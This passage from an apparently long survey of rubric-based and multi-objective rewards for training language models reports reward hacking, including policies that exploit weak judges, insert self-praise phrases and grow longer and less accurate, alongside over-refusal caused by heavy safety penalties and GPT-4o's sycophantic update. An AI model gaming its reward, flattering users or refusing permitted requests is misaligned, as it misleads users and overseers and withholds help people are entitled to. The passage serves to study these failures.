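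They report that the system beats strong open scalar reward models on four benchmarks and yields better policies when it replaces a scalar reward model. They do not train the judge, so there is no comparison on the same training data. The gains could come from the judge's general ability as much as from checking the items separately.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) takes its pairs from the policy itself. At each step, OnlineRubrics compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new items. About eight remain after it removes duplicates. This method can catch faults that appear only during training, but it doesn't use old preference labels.

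The table compares policies trained on the same prompts with different rewards. The first two columns of results come from training on general prompts, and the last from training on expert science and mathematics prompts.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Score on expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.6 |
| One overall mark, no rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% | 36.7 |
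| Rubrics written by o3-mini | 39.5% | 28.2% | 37.1 |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.2 |
| People's rubrics plus new items | 55.0% | 30.4% | 41.5 |

OnlineRubrics beat the overall mark by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 3.5 after correction for length, so much of its apparent advantage may come from longer answers. On general prompts, the rubrics that o3-mini wrote in advance did no better overall than a single mark, which suggests that splitting a judgement into items doesn't help much if the items are poor.

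### Overlapping items and missing ones

Two items in the bicarbonate rubric reward the same calculation. Together they are worth 1.7 points, while the safe dose is worth 1.0, so the overlap unintentionally gives the arithmetic more weight than the recommendation.

Liu and colleagues looked for redundancy in an existing set of rubrics, most of which had at least seven items. They removed one to three items at random and retrained the judge. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 points from 95.65%, so the removed items apparently added little to choosing the winner. They might still matter for training a policy, because a policy can learn to exploit an item even if it rarely decides between two responses.

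A missing item can do more harm. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full marks as one that adds something useful. They also describe policies that learned to include self-praise in their answers, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which judges accepted as true.

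They derive a limit on how far missing items can mislead training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of pass-or-fail criteria, some of which the rubric lists with the right weights. If $g$ is the training update under the true reward and $\hat g$ the update under the rubric, then

$$\lVert g-\hat g\rVert \le C \sum_{k\in\text{missing}} |w_k| ,$$

where $C$ depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit, though the actual error needn't fall with it. An invented item, or a real one with the wrong weight, can make the update worse.

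### Policies that exploit the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's improvement comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini judged one pair of runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

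Before training, they compared several candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict. The figures are shares of all item verdicts on medical prompts.

| Judge | Agrees with panel | Passes an item the panel fails | Fails an item the panel passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

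The weakest judge passed far too much that should have failed. Mistakes of this kind are the dangerous ones in training, because a policy can learn to produce answers that get undeserved passes.

To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the items that the training judge had begun to pass since the last check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new passes that all three panel members reject:

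$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N},$$

where $N$ is 1 for a new pass and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise over time. The medical result was much the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

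On HealthBench, the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end, while the one trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the second policy peaked, so a developer who followed only that reward wouldn't have known when to stop training.

The researchers sorted about 53,000 undeserved passes by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of an item, as when the full-dose answer showed the calculation but didn't lower the dose. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or hadn't supported, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but they were split among the three causes in almost the same proportions. This suggests that items with several requirements are prone to these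 errors whichever model is the judge, and that splitting them could help.

The panel can be wrong, since its members agree with human graders only about as well as the graders agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once. The difference between the judges is probably too large for either limitation to explain.

### Policies that satisfy the rubric and get worse

A better judge doesn't help with faults the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the model it started from. Panel judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges worked without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

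On scales from 1 to 7, the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher on completeness but 2.91 lower on conciseness, 1.10 lower on relevance, 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that depended on avoiding something undesirable or on the judge checking whether a claim was true. Over training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The policy's answers became longer and contained more false claims.

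A halo effect may have exaggerated the decline, if judges who disliked the length marked the answers down on accuracy too. But the rise in false claims comes from a separate count, so some of the decline is probably real. The rising HealthBench scores can't show whether it is, because about three-quarters of that benchmark's weight also goes to what an answer contains.

A policy can therefore still trade accuracy for another quality when each rubric item gets a separate verdict. Separate verdicts make the trade easier to find because a developer can see which items improved, but only for qualities the rubric lists.

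Some newer work tries to limit this kind of hacking, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes as overfitting to a single estimate of what matters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at every step so that the policy can't optimise against one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether developers can detect hacking early by building known biases into a judge and looking for when a policy starts to exploit them.

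### What small judges get wrong

Large judges are expensive, so Xie and colleagues tested whether models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters could check rubric items instead. They tried three ways of getting a verdict: having the model write it out, comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", and training a probe on verdicts from GPT-4o. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal representation as input.

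The table gives agreement with GPT-4o on science rubrics, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts passes and fails equally.

| Judge size | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Small models apparently represent whether an answer meets a rubric item much better than they can state it. The probes had an advantage, since they were trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and the other methods weren't. But when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on such verdicts, its written verdicts reached only 0.71. On a second set of rubrics, which had a fixed six-item format, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts did slightly better than the probe.

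All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which makes mistakes too. When the researchers audited its verdicts, they disagreed with it mostly on softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, and less on facts or explicit constraints. Empathy is probably one of the softer qualities, so the judge may measure it badly even if a rubric lists it separately from accuracy.

### What the checking costs

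With 16 answers per question and 7.5 items per rubric, checking every item in its own call takes 120 calls per question, compared with 16 for an overall mark. Mahmoud and colleagues had each judge check the whole rubric in one call, as *Rubric Dropout* does. This takes far fewer calls, but the language models that marked Portuguese essays showed about twice as much halo when they scored all the criteria together.

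More elaborate methods require further computation. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as a judge without rubrics. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave that judge the same token budget by letting it vote over several attempts, C2 still led by two to three points. OnlineRubrics needs eight comparisons by o3-mini for each prompt, in addition to the ordinary grading.

Small judges can save a lot of time. Xie and colleagues trained one policy with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and another with written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger judge took 10.7 times as long, and the policy trained with it got a lower rubric score (0.594 against 0.643). However, Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that a higher rubric score does not necessarily mean better answers.

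Reducing the human work is harder. For OnlineRubrics, annotators and experts wrote about 49,000 items for 3,364 training prompts, averaging 10 items for general prompts and 18 for expert ones. They also checked two to six answers to each of 1,000 prompts to help the researchers choose a judge. CDRRM needs far less new human work, because its rubric-writing model was almost as good after 1,000 labelled pairs as after 12,000. On HealthBench, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked as well as human-written ones, so an expert may sometimes need to supply only one good answer instead of a list of items.

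## Combining the separate scores again

A developer who scores safety, accuracy and empathy separately still has to give GRPO a single number for each response. The policy learns from one number either way, so separating the criteria may seem pointless.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward is enough* that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They describe learning with several objectives as a special case that a general method for maximising reward would also solve. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single number is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They add that maximising a weighted sum can't reach some good compromises, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities.

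Both limits are real, but neither rules out a single reward. Suppose a model can give a safe but useless answer (1 for safety, 0 for helpfulness), a helpful but unsafe one (0 and 1), or a compromise that scores 0.45 on both. No weighted average selects the compromise, because one of the extremes always gets at least 0.5. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward does select it, and still gives a single number. A single number can't represent strict priorities between criteria that vary continuously, but GRPO compares a limited group of responses, and a developer can turn any ranking of 16 responses into the numbers 1 to 16. ProMedical's penalty for safety violations has a similar effect.

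The better argument for separate scores is that they let people see, change and check the trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues note that after a bad outcome, the only explanation available from a system with one reward is that the action had the highest reward. With separate objectives, an investigator can find out which trade-off led to the action and what the system would have done under a different one. They also argue that engineers are rarely the right people to settle ethical trade-offs, so whoever is responsible needs to see the options.

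*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives an example of such a check. It trains search agents on the quality of their final answer, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus for finding useful material. Before training on the combined reward, the researchers applied several bonus weights to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts. They chose a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, though an answer worth 0.4 with the full bonus still beats one worth 0.6 with none. They couldn't have compared weights this way with only an overall score for each attempt.

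The objection still holds in some cases. If a developer learns the weights from holistic labels, as with ArmoRM's gate, the trade-off is as hard to interpret as those labels. If a halo effect has distorted the separate scores, an audit will show the wrong trade-off. And the policy is trained only on the combined score, so a bad combination rule harms it as much as a bad single score would.

### What different rules do with the same scores

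Response A from the earlier example has scores of 0.9 for safety, 0.6 for accuracy and 0.3 for empathy, and response B has 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Which response scores higher overall depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.67 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.3 | 0.4 | B |
| Safety of at least 0.5, then the average | 0.60 | Excluded | A |
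| Safety first, other criteria only to break ties | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |

An average lets a high score on any criterion make up for a low score on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, B would still win if its safety score fell to 0.25. A would win only if safety had more than 41% of the weight, with the rest split equally between accuracy and empathy.

Using the lowest score as the overall score prevents high scores on several criteria from making up for a terrible score on one. But it works only if a score of 0.3 is equally bad on every criterion. Here it picks B, the unsafe response, because A's empathy score is slightly lower than B's safety score. It also gives the policy no reward for improving a response on any criterion except the lowest-scoring one.

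A safety minimum needs a score with a meaningful absolute level, which ordinary Bradley–Terry scores don't have. A minimum of 0.5 would also exclude a response at 0.49 and admit one at 0.51, even though that difference is probably smaller than the judge's error.

Ranking by safety first has the opposite problem, because even a tiny difference in safety overrides everything else. With continuous scores, two responses almost never tie on safety, so accuracy and empathy would hardly ever count. ProMedical avoids this by counting whole violations, which makes ties common.

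None of these rules can correct bad scores. If the halo effect inflates B's safety rating to 0.65, as in the earlier example, B passes the minimum and also wins when safety comes first.

A refusal that only says "ask a pharmacist" might score 1 for safety and 0 for everything else. Ranking by safety first would place it above response A, which gives the same advice and also explains the danger. Requiring a minimum safety score would avoid this, as long as some useful answer meets the minimum. If every useful answer in a GRPO group falls below it, only the refusal is rewarded.

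A large penalty can also teach the policy to refuse, even when most useful answers are safe. If a useful answer scores 0.5 more than a refusal and each violation subtracts 2, the policy gets a higher average reward by refusing once the chance of a violation exceeds 25%. The judge's false alarms count towards that 25%.

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) warn in *RUBAS* that coarse safety rewards may make agents refuse too readily. Their method separately scores an agent's choice of tools, its inputs to those tools, its final response and its helpfulness. The penalty for breaking a strict rule applies only to the score that rule belongs to, so the other three still count. They compared this with a simpler reward that, for harmful requests, gave credit only for refusing without using any tool. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score across four safety tests was 15.9% with RUBAS and 24.2% with the simpler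 reward.

Their results don't show that the simpler reward caused excessive refusals, though. The model trained on it did slightly better on ordinary tool use (80.8% against 79.5%), but harmless tasks are a poor test of excessive refusal, which should be worst on borderline requests. Training another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, with the simpler reward collapsed, but the symptoms included repetitive text and a failure to call tools, so excessive caution may not be the explanation.

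Strict rules can also lower general quality. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three models with rubrics and compared a veto, a lowest-score rule and weighted sums. At every model size, both strict rules scored lower than either weighted sum on the average of six benchmarks, by 2.7 to 5.1 points. Most of these benchmarks test writing, reasoning and general chat, where a veto has little benefit, so the results are weak evidence about whether a veto is worth the loss in quality when it is used to prevent dangerous advice.

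### Leaving the trade-off to a judge

A developer could give the criteria to a language model and let it weigh them. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than a fixed sum. The trade-off between criteria then depends on which model the developer picks.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, measured how much judges differ in this respect. They asked 21 language models to choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs. The models also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, one attribute at a time and in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. Two judges agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons when they picked different winners, and on 91.9% when they picked the same one.

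For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two responses gave the better home workout plan. All 19 found response B more specific, and the 18 with a consistent view of which was more insightful all chose response A. They apparently disagreed about which quality mattered more.

The 85.9% figure makes agreement look broader than it is, because it excludes two judges with a strong bias towards one position and any comparison in which a judge changed its answer when the order changed. Agreement also varied widely between attributes. When judges picked different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. Disagreements about accuracy may therefore come from different readings of the facts as much as from different priorities.

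Cao and colleagues looked at cases where both judges had clear views on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of these cases. Across the full dataset, judges disagreed on the winner about 26% of the time. Agreeing on attributes therefore seems to remove some of the disagreement about winners, but far from all of it, although the two samples aren't strictly comparable.

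They then used each judge's attribute comparisons to predict its overall choices. The resulting weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. One Gemma model put more weight on empathy than on correctness. A developer who replaced the judge could therefore change the trade-off between attributes without editing the rubric.

Setting the weights explicitly avoids this. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from reference labels for each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The gain was four points without RM-Bench, where differences in style make the labels easy to predict. With 256 labels per dataset, new weights beat fine-tuning on all four judges compared, but with all the training data, fine-tuning was better on three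 of them.

### Safe RLHF: a penalty that adjusts during training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced fixed weights with a limit on harm. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared responses separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer would win on helpfulness and a refusal on harmlessness.

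The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness labels train a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the more harmful response, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and each $s$ is $+1$ for a response marked unsafe and $-1$ for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the score the absolute level that a safety limit needs.

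Training then looks for a policy that solves

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. In practice, the policy maximises $R-\lambda C$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ changes during training. If the average cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm costs more. When the policy is safely within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The policy still gets one number at each step, but developers set a limit on harm instead of guessing its price.

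Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. On their test prompts, many of which were designed to provoke harm, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also preferred the final model on helpfulness, by 364 Elo points. But each round added new data, including new attacks by researchers from the second round on, so the improvement can't all be attributed to separate labels.

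Dai and colleagues tested the separation more directly in a smaller comparison. They had crowdworkers relabel the first-round responses with one overall preference. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 61.65% of these labels, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. A policy trained on the overall labels became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. This is some of the best evidence that merging criteria in the label harms the policy, but it isn't a clean test, because Safe RLHF also had the yes-or-no safety marks and an adjustable multiplier, and GPT-4 judged the results.

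They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should produce much the same policy, so Safe RLHF's advantage may be mostly that it finds a good weight without a compute-intensive search.

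The limit applies only to the average cost, which is a serious weakness. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +5 average −0.4, so the policy meets a limit of zero despite one very harmful response. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost below zero but found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses the same average limit for the same reason, and notes that Safe RLHF requires a lot of computation because it involves training three models.

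Later methods change different parts of the design. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and SafeDPO trains the policy by supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. That paper's method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images.

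### Comparing policies criterion by criterion

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, avoid weights by asking how often one policy beats another on each criterion. The developer specifies a target set $S$ of acceptable results, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and at least 40% on speed. If $P(\pi,\pi')$ lists how often policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ on each criterion, the Blackwell winner is

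$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\;\mathrm{distance}\big(P(\pi,\pi'),\,S\big).$$

The Blackwell winner is the policy that comes closest to the target set against its toughest opponent. It is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs at once. Bhatia and colleagues prove that a suitable target set can reproduce any choice of weights, but that some Blackwell winners cannot be reproduced by any weights.

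Blackwell winners are often random mixtures of responses. Suppose 90% of raters find response A safer than response B, 90% find B more empathetic, and the target is to win 40% of comparisons on each criterion. Always giving A wins only 10% of the empathy comparisons against B, which misses the target by 30 points. Tossing a coin between A and B wins at least 30% on both criteria against either response, so it misses by at most 10 points and is the Blackwell winner.

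A mixture of driving styles may suit passengers, but giving half of patients the unsafe answer is not an acceptable compromise. Even with the safety target raised to 50%, the winner would still give B 37.5% of the time if the distance is the largest shortfall on any criterion, as in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment. The method balances a missed safety target against shortfalls on the other criteria, so missing it doesn't rule an option out.

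In the experiment, fifty people compared five policies for simulated driving, both overall and on five criteria, including speed, predictability and collision risk. Policy C won overall and under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. They had also chosen two target sets in advance, and each produced a different mixture. When 41 people compared these mixtures with C, 66% preferred one mixture to C, but 71% preferred C to the other.

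Bhatia and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the successful mixture, but they needed only one of their two mixtures to win, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study does show that a target set needs as much care as a set of weights. The method is also hard to apply directly to chatbots, because the number of comparisons it needs grows with the square of the number of options, and a language model can write practically unlimited responses.

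### How GRPO merges scores again

Even a carefully weighted sum can lose information inside GRPO, because GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with two responses and two pass-or-fail criteria. Their method, GDPO, normalises each criterion separately within the group and then adds the results. (It also rescales the totals across the whole batch, which the table leaves out.)

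| First response meets | Second response meets | Second response's GRPO score | Second response's GDPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither criterion | One criterion | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Neither criterion | Both criteria | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Accuracy only | Warmth only | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, the second response gets no extra credit for meeting both criteria. GDPO doubles its credit but doesn't break the tie in the last row.

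Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO also keeps such differences, but in their example the separate scores cancel when added. Two of the three responses meet only the first criterion, and each gets 0.58 − 0.58 = 0. The third meets only the second criterion and gets −1.15 + 1.15 = 0. The scores always cancel when there are two equally weighted criteria and every response has the same total, because whatever one response gains on one criterion it loses on the other. With three or more criteria, GDPO can separate responses with equal totals.

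GDPO also prevents one criterion from dominating merely because its scores vary more. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, uses GDPO for this reason. But the size of a difference can matter. In a group of only responses A and B from the safety example, the better response on each criterion gets 0.71 and the worse one gets −0.71. GDPO then amounts to a majority vote among the criteria, so A's lead of 0.5 on safety counts no more than B's lead of 0.1 on accuracy.

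Larger groups give a more useful result for rare failures. If 15 of 16 responses are safe and one isn't, the unsafe one gets −3.75 on safety. When half the responses meet a criterion, those that fail it get only about −0.97. However, if the safety judge wrongly marked one response unsafe and the other 15 safe, that response would also get −3.75.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and code, using criteria that programs can check. Over five runs on tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It followed the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, a small DeepSeek model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit with GDPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly avoided the drop in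 accuracy seen with GRPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate in a few other mathematics tests, despite the paper's claim that GDPO did better in all settings.

The same experiments weaken the claim that separate scores make a trade-off easy to adjust. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for answers under 4,000 tokens. Being brief is much easier than being correct, so the models quickly learned to be brief and at first became less accurate. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and the share rose clearly only when the weight fell to a quarter.

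Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a larger DeepSeek model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could likewise count empathy only when safety is at least 0.5. Response A would then average 0.60 and B 0.37, but B would still get credit for its accuracy, which it would lose under a full veto.

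### Moving weight to unmet criteria

Focal Reward changes the weights as training proceeds. Huang and colleagues observe that models soon satisfy easy criteria such as fluency, but a sum with fixed weights keeps rewarding those criteria. In one example, the prompt asks for role play in the first person, and the fixed-weight sum ranks a polished, detailed answer highly even though it isn't in the first person.

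For each group of eight responses, their method first computes ordinary rewards from the starting weights. It then estimates how well the responses already satisfy each criterion, counting high-reward responses more. This gives a number $P_k$ between 0 and 1 for criterion $k$, and the new weight is

$$w_k' \propto w_k\,(1-P_k+\epsilon)^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and the weights keep the same total as before. The responses are then compared again with the new weights, at almost no extra cost because the judge's scores stay the same.

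Focal Reward beat the best fixed weights by an average of 1.38 to 2.50 points, depending on the model. The paper reports that Focal Reward won all 18 comparisons across three models and six benchmarks, but this counts the better of two versions each time. When each version is compared with fixed weights from the same starting point, Focal Reward still won 35 of 36 comparisons. For the smallest model, the pass rate on hard criteria in general prompts rose from 39.2% to 47.4%, while the pass rate on easy ones barely changed. Updating the weights during training seems essential, because when Huang and colleagues kept the first set of new weights throughout, the average score on four benchmarks was 46.0, about the same as with equal weights.

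The method is risky for safety because it reduces the weight of any criterion that good responses usually meet. Suppose safety and depth start with equal weights, and the better responses average 0.95 on safety and 0.5 on depth. Safety's share then falls from 50% to about 1%, so an unsafe response with a little more depth can outscore a safe one. The weight recovers only after unsafe responses become common among the high scorers. When violations are rare, GDPO does the opposite and penalises them heavily.

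A low score may also mean that an item is badly written or that the judge misreads it. Focal Reward would then shift weight to that item. Developers could reduce both risks by keeping safety outside the reweighting and checking items that no response satisfies.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy incident

Adding a reward signal can shift the balance even if the existing ones stay the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

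OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, and that their relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which Silver and colleagues had also suggested as a source of reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

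OpenAI published no weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. The frank answer has the higher combined score as long as approval has less than a third of the total weight. Above that, the flattering answer wins, even though it scores lower on the primary signal.

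The incident is weak evidence about user ratings in particular. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to memory and newer training data may also have contributed. It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have tested the signal's effect directly.

OpenAI's update shows that separate signals reveal a trade-off only if someone measures the quality at risk. OpenAI knew which signals it was combining, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The model did well in offline tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway.
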